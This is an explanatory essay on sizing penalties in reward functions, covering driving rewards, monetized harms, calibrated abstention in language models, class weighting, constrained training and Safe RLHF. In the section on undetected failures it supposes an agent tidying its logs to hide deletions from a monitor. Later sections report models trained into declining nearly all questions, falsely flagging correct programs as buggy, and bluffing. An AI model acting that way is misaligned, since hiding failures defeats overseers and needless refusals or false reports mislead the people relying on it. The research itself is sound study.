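Tuning can also fit a reward too closely to the algorithm used for testing. In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners that Knox reports, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. In a related study, experts wrote rewards for a simple game about finding food and water, and 68% overfitted them in this way. With one common algorithm, one participant's first reward led to an average score of 138,092, while their final choice led to 1,031.

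Driving rewards don't seem to have improved much since the audit. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes many that use a fixed crash penalty set by hand, the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A few vary the penalty with what the car hit, its speed or the damage it did. The CARLA reward is one of those tied to damage, which shows that a well-designed penalty achieves little if its weight is close to zero. Most of the rewards add up their terms without weights, and the review finds that they consistently overlook economic costs. The review covers several of the same papers as the audit and doesn't calculate indifference points, so it can't show whether the newest rewards would pass.

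### Putting every outcome in money

The penalty is hard to set partly because a designer has no obvious way to compare a meter of progress with a dented door. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in a currency. The reward for a drive would be the change it makes to the expected net profit of everyone affected, including passengers, other road users and the public. The designer would not need separate weights, because dollar amounts can be added directly. The designer still has to count each loss only once. For example, a crash penalty and a charge for repairs both include the damage to the car.

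Government agencies already put a price on some outcomes that seem to have none. They use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death, which was the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020. At that price, a car's penalty for a maneuver that adds a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone should be about 1.2 cents, so the maneuver may be worth it if it saves a passenger ten seconds.

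Researchers on classification (sorting cases into categories) reached a similar position earlier, under the name of cost-sensitive learning. Charles Elkan's 2001 paper on its foundations starts from a table of what each kind of correct and incorrect decision costs, and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. For a filter that blocks dangerous commands, if correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to block a command when

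probability that it is dangerous > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If wrongly blocking a harmless command costs $1 and letting a destructive one through costs $9,999, the filter should block any command with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destructive. The costs affect only this threshold, so the designer can change them without retraining the filter, as long as its probability estimates are accurate.

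*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2024) defines a driving reward in euros. A simulated truck has to cover 2.2 km of highway among 15 cars. The reward subtracts €0.50 per kilowatt-hour of electricity and €50 per hour for the driver, and adds €2.78 for arriving, which is the expected cost of the trip plus 20%. It subtracts €1,000 for a collision, a near collision or leaving the road.

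At these prices, the trained truck drove at only 2.4 meters per second and arrived on 3.6% of its trips. When Pathare and colleagues multiplied the payment for arriving by 36, the truck arrived on 98.8%.

| | Real prices | Arrival payment × 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 3.6% | 98.8% |
| Crashed or left the road | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Energy and driver cost per trip | €6.88 | €3.58 |
| Result per trip at real prices | about −€37 | about −€9 |

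The last row is not in the paper. It applies the real prices to both trucks and leaves out near collisions, which the paper does not report. Measured by those prices, the truck trained on them did worse than the other truck, and worse than a truck that stood still and lost only about €7 in wages. So the prices don't explain its behavior, because a better learner would have found a more profitable behavior under the same prices. The profit on a good trip, about €0.46, was probably too small to learn from.

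But the inflated payment is a bad guide to whether the truck is ready for the road. At real prices, it takes about 2,150 profitable trips to pay for one crash, so the truck has to average about 4,700 km per crash to match the 0 it would earn by staying in the depot. Multiplying the payment by 36 cuts that distance to about 24 km. The trained truck averaged about 270 km between crashes or departures from the road, enough to justify deploying it under the inflated payment but not at real prices. A designer can train with the inflated payment and use real prices to decide whether to deploy, as Knox and colleagues recommend.

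### Failures that nobody notices

A penalty only works if something triggers it. Suppose a deletion does harm worth 1,000 tasks, and the penalty is 1,000, but the monitoring program detects only 40% of deletions. The average penalty for a deletion is then 400, which is below the break-even figure of 505, so the learner chooses the fast policy even though the designer knew exactly how much harm a deletion does.

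If the program detects a fraction q of failures, the penalty has to be

harm ÷ q

which here is 1,000 ÷ 0.4 = 2,500. Economists use the same correction for human offenders. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people respond to the expected punishment, so a harsher penalty can make up for a lower chance of being caught. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied this to court damages in the 1990s. If an injurer escapes liability three times in four, a court that wants to deter the harm should award four times the loss.

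To estimate q, a designer can stage deletions on a copy of the data and count how many the monitor catches. This works only if real failures are as easy to notice as staged ones, and the correction has other weaknesses too:

- Detection may differ between policies. If the monitor catches 80% of the careful policy's deletions but only 20% of the fast policy's, one average value of q will undercharge the fast policy.
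- The agent may be able to change q. An agent that tidies up its logs after a deletion lowers its expected penalty, and the larger the penalty, the more it gains by hiding. Fines for people have the same problem.
- A larger penalty also multiplies the cost of false alarms. If the monitor wrongly reports a deletion in one task in 1,000, a penalty of 2,500 costs even a harmless agent 2.5 points per task, more than it earns.
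- The learner has less to learn from. With only 40% of deletions detected, it needs two and a half times as many tasks to receive the same number of penalties.

If q is zero for some kind of failure, no penalty is large enough. Improving the monitor is usually better than raising the penalty because it helps with all four problems.

### Choosing a confidence level instead of a price

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) agree that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the harm the answer is likely to do, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They suggest choosing an acceptable level of confidence and calculating the penalty from it.

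Their subject is the plausible falsehoods that language models produce when they don't know an answer. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point and never loses one. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

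c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so the indifference point is exactly the chosen confidence. The penalty is 1 for a confidence of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2), 9 for 90%, and 9,999 for 99.99%.

Stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect on leading models in 2025. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, those rates give an average score below −9 points per question, while a model that always declined would have scored 0.

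Training with the penalty worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems, giving each copy a different penalty for wrong answers. The last three columns below show the calculated scores for three of those copies if the actual penalty for an error were 0, 1 or 10 points.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score, error costs 0 | Score, error costs 1 | Score, error costs 10 |
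|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each of these copies does best when scored with the penalty it trained on. When the researchers compared all five copies, the matching one did best at only three of the five penalties. But training with a penalty that is too high or too low clearly worsens results. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 left about a third of the problems unanswered, which is wasteful if errors do little harm.

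A single model that adjusts to whatever confidence the user asks for would be more convenient than several copies. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports an attempt to train one by putting a random confidence level t and its penalty in each prompt, but the model's error rate hardly changed with t.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure reported in that 2025 paper and traced it to group normalization. Most groups of attempts contained only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty had no effect, as with the deletion agent. When they left out the division by the standard deviation, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to t. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy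 on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Putting the division back removed the effect.

Without the division, the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few prompts can dominate the training. He and colleagues multiply every reward for a given t by the same positive number, which doesn't change when answering is the better choice. Multiplying by 1 − t, for example, gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. When they used this scaling from the start, the model did not learn to tell the targets apart, so they phased it in during training. A real learner needs rewards of a workable size as well as the right ratio of penalty to reward, which is all that matters for a perfect learner.

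The model also fell well short of its targets where it was least accurate. On a test of obscure facts, it got about 5% right when it had to answer every question. When it could choose which questions to answer, its accuracy on those was on average 38 percentage points below the target, hardly better than with ordinary training. A penalty sets how confident a model should be before it answers, but the model can still misjudge its own confidence. The training targets also stopped at 0.9, which corresponds to a penalty of 9, far below the 9,999 that a one-in-10,000 failure rate would need.

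### Harms that are hard to price

The truck's €1,000 penalty for a collision covers only the part of an insurance claim that its owner pays. The reward leaves out what the insurer pays and what the people in the other car suffer. The same omission could change the deletion agent's policy. If the firm that runs the agent loses 400 tasks' worth of work to a deletion and its customers lose another 2,000, a penalty based on the firm's losses alone is 400, which is below the break-even figure of 505. Including the customers' losses raises it to 2,400, far above that figure. Knox and colleagues would count everyone's losses, but a company has little financial reason to do so unless a law or a contract makes it pay for them.

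Other losses have no agreed price. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and doesn't imply that anyone would accept $11.6 million to die. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert one into another. Even progress is hard to value. If the reward is proportional to distance, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. A designer can still assign numbers to these outcomes, but the numbers reflect a judgment about what matters, and other people should be able to see and dispute it.

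Past losses can also be misleading when a few are enormous. Suppose 99 deletions in 100 do only 100 tasks' worth of harm, because someone restores a backup, and the hundredth does 1,000,000 tasks' worth by ruining a company. The average harm is about 10,100 tasks' worth. But a firm with records of 50 deletions has about a 60% chance of having seen only the smaller losses, and it would then set the penalty at 100. If losses ten times as large are always at least a tenth as likely, the average is infinite, and more records will not settle it. The designer then has to cap the loss somewhere, perhaps at the value of the whole company, and treat anything worse as equal to the cap.

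When harm is irreversible, the owner may object to trading it for more finished tasks at any price, since another 10,000 tasks wouldn't bring back a destroyed archive. Such an owner needs a limit on deletions instead of a price.

A designer can set a penalty for a failure without knowing how often the failure will happen, as long as the penalty is applied only when it does. The designer does need the probability to check the reward by hand, to penalize a risky action before anything goes wrong, or to decide whether to deploy the agent. Even then, a rough estimate can be enough. Suppose the fast policy's deletion rate could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The break-even penalty is about 50 in the first case and about 5,600 in the second. If a deletion does harm worth 50,000 tasks, the careful policy is better either way.

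If the harm is 1,000, the choice of policy depends on how likely each rate is. If the two rates are equally likely, their average gives a break-even penalty of about 99, and the harm exceeds it, which favors the careful policy. If the higher rate has a 1% chance, the break-even penalty is about 2,600, which favors the fast policy. A designer with no evidence for either set of odds can get either answer by choosing the odds, and expressing the harm in dollars won't change that.

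## When does a larger or asymmetric penalty backfire?

A penalty that matches the harm ranks policies correctly, but training directly on it can still give a worse result than training on a milder penalty, because the penalty also affects what the system learns during training. The clearest evidence comes from classifiers, since researchers can score them with the same penalties they used in training.

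### Weighting missed pneumonia 99 to 1

A missed case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm is an inconvenience. Engineers usually account for this difference by giving pneumonia images a larger weight in the classifier's training loss, the number that training minimizes. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the larger weight helps.

They trained a standard 121-layer network on a public collection of chest X-rays, using 91,324 images that each had a single label. One version counted errors on pneumonia images 99 times as heavily as errors on other images. The other version trained without weights, and the researchers then adjusted its predictions with a formula:

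adjusted probability of pneumonia = 99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

where q is the probability the network gave. They scaled the weights so that both versions started from the same expected loss, trained each version five times, and scored both by the 99-to-1 loss on images held out from training.

The network trained on the weighted loss scored 0.805, and the one adjusted afterwards scored 0.749, which is 7% lower (lower is better). The adjusted network did better in every run and after every pass through the data. Autor and colleagues repeated the test with three other lung and heart conditions. They also tried a different kind of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, with the extra weight on the hardest category in each.

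| Category with the extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
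| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The decision score evaluates the final classifications by the same 99-to-1 priorities, and higher is better. It improved less than the loss did, and for two conditions it didn't improve at all. The score is also noisy. Only about 0.3% of the training images show pneumonia, so if the test images have the same share, the pneumonia result depends on about 55 images that show the condition.

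Without the adjustment, the unweighted network did worse on the weighted loss than the network trained with weights, so the designer still has to apply the costs at some point.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a classifier learns the likelihood of pneumonia from how it chooses an answer given that likelihood. Weighting produces the right choice. With weights of 99 to 1, a doctor should act on any risk above 1%, and the formula turns a 1% risk into exactly 50%.

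But the formula also turns a risk of 10% into 92%, 50% into 99%, and 90% into 99.9%. A network trained on the weighted loss should give nearly the same answer for all three, so learning to distinguish them lowers the loss very little. Suppose the network puts a group of patients at 50%, and some detail in the images would split them evenly into patients at 10% and patients at 90%. Learning to use that detail lowers the ordinary loss by 0.37 per patient. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which keep the ratio and average 1, it lowers the loss by 0.017, about a twentieth as much. Scaling up all the weights doesn't solve this, because engineers would have to shrink each training step to match.

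This theory works only for an imperfect learner. A doctor who acts on any risk above 1% has little use for the difference between 10% and 90%, so the weighted loss correctly gives little reward for learning it, and a perfect learner would do best with that loss. The theory also requires that the features an imperfect learner uses to separate 10% from 90% help it to identify patients near 1%. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately. By the same calculation, weighting increases the reward for distinguishing among risks below 1%, where most patients fall when 0.3% of images show pneumonia. The theory therefore fits the photographs, whose categories are equally common, better than the X-rays.

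Noise may also be a cause. The training set contains only about 190 pneumonia images, and a weight of 99 gives each image's quirks a large influence. Autor and colleagues consider a statistical explanation of this kind and object that, if it were right, the unweighted network should win even without the adjustment. That objection isn't decisive, because unadjusted probabilities estimate something different and could lose for that reason alone.

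Whatever the cause, the size of the effect depends on the problem. Elkan guessed in 2001 that it wouldn't matter much whether costs are applied during training or afterwards. Earlier work by three of the four researchers found a small difference for a classifier that only had to say whether an X-ray showed pneumonia.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Sometimes a weight has almost no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the class weights from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the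 same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

A weight determines which mistakes a model makes when it has to make some. A large network can label every training image correctly, so it has nothing left to trade off. Training then continues to lower the loss by making the network more confident. For an image that the network already gets right by a margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

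w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This fixed amount matters less as the margins grow.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved a version of this for linear models in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a boundary can separate the training data perfectly, the weights affect how quickly the model approaches its final boundary, but not where that boundary lies. Otherwise, the weights help determine where it lies.

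Convergence can be very slow, so weights can still help before it is complete. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

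In a simplified mathematical model, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. For R = 10,000, that is 100 times as long. Weights that grow with the square root of rarity reduce this ratio to at most √2, about 1.4, for any R. The weighted and unweighted networks eventually reach the same result, so weighting helps only if training stops before the unweighted network catches up.

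That may cover much of ordinary practice, since engineers typically fine-tune BERT, an older language model, for three or four passes, while Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the effect of extreme weights settled. They also found that some common training settings, such as L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters), preserve part of the effect. But the strength of the regularization then changes the effective weights for no principled reason. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, while weights meant to undo the resulting imbalance did not.

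The deletion agent's penalty is less likely to fade in this way. A network can label every photograph correctly, but the agent can't be both as fast as the fast policy and as safe as the careful one, so it has to trade speed against safety however large its network is. Fading is more of a risk for components that train repeatedly on a fixed set of records, such as a monitor that learns to recognize deletions.

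### Agents that learn to do nothing

A penalty that suits a skilled agent can be too large for an untrained one. If an untrained agent deletes data once in 100 tasks, a penalty of 10,000 lowers its average reward by 100 points per task. It then does better by staying idle, like the driving agents that learned to stay parked.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* shows that performance can drop abruptly as a safety penalty increases. The agents played SafeLife, a grid game in which they had to create or remove patterns of living cells without disturbing others nearby. In the removal task, changing the penalty for side effects made little difference while it was small. Once it passed about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and the side effects disappeared only after the agent had given up on the task. No setting in between gave both good performance and safety.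 In the harder creation task, every trained agent scored below one that did nothing, whatever the penalty.

Heavy penalties early in training can also leave an agent exploring only a narrow range of situations afterwards, according to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025). The paper tested this by tightening a limit on the agent's failures, which acts much like raising the penalty. At the strictest setting, the agent didn't move and learned nothing about its task. Resetting an agent's network can overcome this caution, but in the paper's test it led to significantly more failures during training.

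In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a language model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts, with separate penalties for copying the prompt, repeating phrases and several other faults. The penalties could add up to 0.85 on a single post, while typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began to copy familiar text, including its own instructions, and the researchers cut the penalties by 60 to 75%. The evidence is weak because the work is preliminary and gives inconsistent totals for the penalties. Their rule of thumb, that penalties should total at most half a typical reward, would also be useless for rare disasters, because it would limit the deletion penalty to about 0.5, and any penalty below 505 favors the fast policy.

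*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on factual questions with the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which errors lose points and declining to answer scores 0. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

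The model stopped answering easy questions because of the penalties on hard ones. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, and half the questions are easy (95% right) and half are hard (30% right). Answering earns an average of 0.5 points on an easy question and −6 on a hard one, so the ideal policy answers the easy questions and declines the hard ones. But the model uses many of the same parameters to decide whether to answer any question, so the strong push to decline hard questions also makes it more likely to decline easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

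The usual penalty for straying from the original model doesn't prevent it from learning to decline almost every question, because the reward and the penalty both change the model in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so training barely corrects a model that almost always declines. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero because the model has stopped losing points, and a developer who watches only that number sees steady improvement.

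Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or decline. Other systems may be less fragile. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way, kept declining questions for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, though Che and colleagues ran it only once. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a faster recovery on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, their model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything.

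Excess caution can also lead models to report errors that don't exist. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two models to judge whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward. Answering "buggy" earned a larger one, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. When trying to expose a bug in a faulty program earned three times as much on average as calling it correct, the models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, even though calling those programs buggy earned nothing. The habit of answering "buggy" had spread from faulty programs, where it was rewarded more, to correct ones, much as declining spread from hard questions to easy ones.

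### Raising the penalty as skill grows

The usual suggestion is to phase in the penalty, as Knox and colleagues recommended for driving. Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a schedule on logic problems. The model could always collect a small reward for claiming that a statement followed from the given facts, even without a proof. If the statement didn't follow, the model could earn more by showing this, but a flawed demonstration earned nothing. They first trained the model with a high reward for correct demonstrations, which raised its success rate at them from 66% to 77%. They then cut that reward to a level at which the untrained model would have done better by bluffing. In all three runs, the model still gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15%, and none had recovered beyond 47% after 160 steps.

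The schedule worked because the model had become good enough for honesty to earn more reward under the harsher penalties. Likewise, the deletion agent should face the full penalty of 10,000 only once its failure rate is below the indifference point of one deletion in 10,000 tasks. Until then, it has to train on copies of the data, because the lower penalties early in the schedule allow failures that the owner would not accept.

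*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adjusts the penalty automatically. The agent plans with a learned model of its environment, and the method adds a safety cost wherever that model has little training data. The right size for this extra cost is hard to know in advance, so the method adjusts it during training based on the costs the agent actually incurs.

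Starting with a small penalty isn't always best, though. In the grid-world experiments of *ROSARL* (2023), large penalties made training take longer, but small ones produced agents that walked into lava. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that a simulated running robot learned to be safe sooner with larger penalties, though it earned less reward on its task. In that experiment, a backup controller took over when the robot was about to do something dangerous, and the robot was penalized for triggering the takeover. It could therefore be penalized many times without a disaster, and it always had a safe controller to imitate.

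### Rare penalties and false alarms

In the rare batch that contains a deletion, a large penalty can also overwhelm smaller signals, such as an improvement that gets 5% more work done. The update then discourages every step in the failed attempt, including those that had nothing to do with the deletion.

The penalty may also arrive when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of deletions but also raises a false alarm in one task in 1,000, ten times the fast policy's true deletion rate. In a million fast tasks, it correctly reports 90 deletions and wrongly reports about 1,000. About 92% of the penalties therefore fall on tasks in which no data was lost. With a penalty of 10,000, the average scores per task are:

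| | Fast | Careful | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Lost to detected deletions | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Lost to false alarms | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Score | −9.90 | −9.06 | 0 |

The careful policy still scores higher than the fast one, because false alarms lower both scores by the same amount. But doing nothing now scores higher than either, even though the careful policy would score 0.94 without false alarms.

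The ranking of the two working policies is fragile too. The careful policy inspects files before it acts, and a monitor might mistake some of those inspections for the start of a deletion. If this causes one extra false alarm in 10,000 tasks, the careful policy loses another point and falls behind. The careful policy prevents about 89 detected deletions per million tasks, so if it causes more extra false alarms than that, no penalty, however large, will put it ahead.

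If the designer knows the monitor's error rates, a correction is possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a standard formula, which for this monitor becomes

corrected signal = (alarm − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001)

where "alarm" is 1 if the monitor reports a deletion and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this equals the true deletion rate. The paper tested the method on mathematics problems, with a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. Training with the corrected rewards beat training with the noisy ones and came close to training with a perfect checker.

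The correction must be much more accurate when failures are rare. If the designer believes that the false-alarm rate is 0.0009 when it is really 0.001, the corrected signal will show the fast policy's deletion rate as about 2 in 10,000, twice the true rate. This happens because the 10% error in the false-alarm rate is as large as the deletion rate itself.

A common measure of a checker's quality can hide this problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with a checker that makes mistakes and finds that the learning signal is proportional to

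1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If this number is negative, training moves in the wrong direction. The monitor above scores 1 − 0.001 − 0.1 = 0.899, which looks excellent even though most of its alarms are false. The measure doesn't depend on how rare failures are, and the analysis treats every good attempt as equally likely to trigger a false alarm. The result therefore doesn't account for the incentive to idle or the penalty on a careful habit that looks suspicious.

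### Learning the probabilities first

For a classifier, the practical advice from Autor and colleagues is to train for accurate probabilities and apply the costs when deciding. Che and colleagues reached the same advice for language models. In their alternative to the penalty, the model answers every question during training, and the system also reports its confidence c. The reward is

2 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus c)²

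The squared term rewards an accurate report of confidence. Without the first term, a model could score perfectly by always giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them. The penalty for errors applies only after training, as a confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer.

Trained this way, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of the test questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so they haven't shown that a model's own statements of confidence would work as well. However, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty-trained models with one that states its confidence and declines to answer when it falls below a threshold. On mathematics problems, the two approaches did equally well when the scoring didn't penalize errors,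 but the penalty-trained models did better when it did, especially when the penalty was large.

All of these tests involve a single decision, and Autor and colleagues leave out tasks in which one decision affects the next. A classifier in training is shown the right label for every image, whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it is subject to the hot-stove effect. The risk of a command also depends on what else the agent does. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent checks the backup first, so risk estimates made for one policy can be wrong for another.

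An agent could still apply the costs late, as the filter for dangerous commands does, if a separate predictor estimated how likely each proposed action is to destroy data. If skipping a check saves 0.05 and a deletion costs 10,000, the agent should skip the check only when doing so adds less than

0.05 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 200,000

to the probability of a deletion. No huge penalty would then disrupt the agent's training. But the predictor would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 200,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, which takes many recorded failures or a good understanding of what commands do.

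The rule can also choose only among actions the agent proposes. An agent trained only for speed may never have learned to make a backup or do a trial run, and if every action it proposes is risky, the rule can only stop it. The agent has to learn those careful habits in training, and a penalty is one way to teach them.

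## Do constraints work better than penalties?

An owner who can't put a price on a lost database may still be able to set a limit on how many are lost. A constraint lets the designer use that limit directly. The agent maximizes its task reward, while the training program measures deletions separately and tries to keep their rate within the limit.

### A limit instead of a price

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. In its usual form, the problem is to

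maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

If a deletion costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of a deletion, and d is the highest rate the designer will accept. Suppose d is 1 in 100,000 tasks. The fast policy deletes data at ten times this rate, and the careful policy at a tenth of it. The agent can earn slightly more than the careful policy does by picking a policy at random before each task, with a 1 in 11 chance of picking the fast one. Its deletion rate is then exactly 1 in 100,000, and its average task reward is 0.9545 instead of 0.95.

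That mixture is the best solution to the constrained problem, even though it deletes data ten times as often as the careful policy, because a limit gives the agent no reason to be safer than the limit requires.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to keep a penalty but let training choose its size. The penalty weight, λ, is called a Lagrange multiplier. It usually starts small, and the training program then repeats three steps:

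1. Run a batch of tasks with the current policy, and record the reward and the cost separately.
2. Update the policy to increase reward − λ × cost.
3. Add step size × (measured cost − d) to λ, but never let it fall below zero.

While the agent breaks the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for each deletion. Once the agent is within the limit, λ falls. For the deletion agent, λ should settle near the break-even penalty of 505 without anyone having to calculate that figure.

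The multiplier has a clear advantage over a penalty tuned by hand because it adjusts automatically. In the earlier example, an update to the fast policy made a fixed penalty of 600 too small, whereas a multiplier would rise to about 1,010 and hold the deletion rate where it was. But the limit doesn't depend on how valuable the work is, so an agent whose tasks became a hundred times more useful would still have the same limit on deletions. If the designer sets d to zero, only an idle agent can comply, so λ keeps growing until the agent stops working.

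### A best policy that has to toss a coin

If some policy meets the limit with room to spare, the best multiplier gives the penalized problem the same optimal value as the constrained one. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) relies on a condition of this kind. But fixing the best multiplier as an ordinary weight does not make the constraint unnecessary, for reasons Csaba Szepesvári explains in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

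The example has two states, left and right, and two rewards. An agent on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. An agent on the right can only stay there, earning +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the average of the second reward must be at least 0.

Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four. If it always moves right, it breaks the limit. If it always stays, it keeps well within the limit but earns little. The best policy stays with probability 2/3:

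| Policy on the left | Main reward | Second reward | Sum, with a multiplier of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

No fixed weight on the second reward makes the policy the designer wants score higher than all the others. The best multiplier here is 1, where every policy scores the same. At any smaller weight the agent should always move, and at any larger weight it should always stay. The deletion agent has the same problem at a penalty of 505. The fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of them tie, so a learner could settle on the fast policy and exceed the limit tenfold.

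Training therefore has to keep adjusting λ. Szepesvári argues that λ should adapt faster than the policy, although according to his post, nearly all papers that give the two different speeds make λ the slower one. In a small simulation, the policy converged slowly and with some oscillation when λ was faster, but kept swinging between its extremes when λ was slower.

Randomized policies are also awkward in practice. If an agent skips a safety check at random and a customer loses a database, the decision is hard to justify to that customer. If the designer rules out randomness, finding out whether any policy meets the limits becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem. The right mixture also depends on where the agent starts. If it started on the left only half the time, it could always move right and still meet the limit. An agent tuned on one workload can therefore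 break its limit on another.

### Constraints in language model training

Researchers have used multipliers to train language models since at least 2023, when Dai, Pan and colleagues separated helpfulness from harm in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers ranked answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

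Dai and colleagues used one set of rankings to train a reward model and the other to train a cost model, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model of the time, on reward minus λ times cost, adjusting λ to follow a moving average of the cost. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful.

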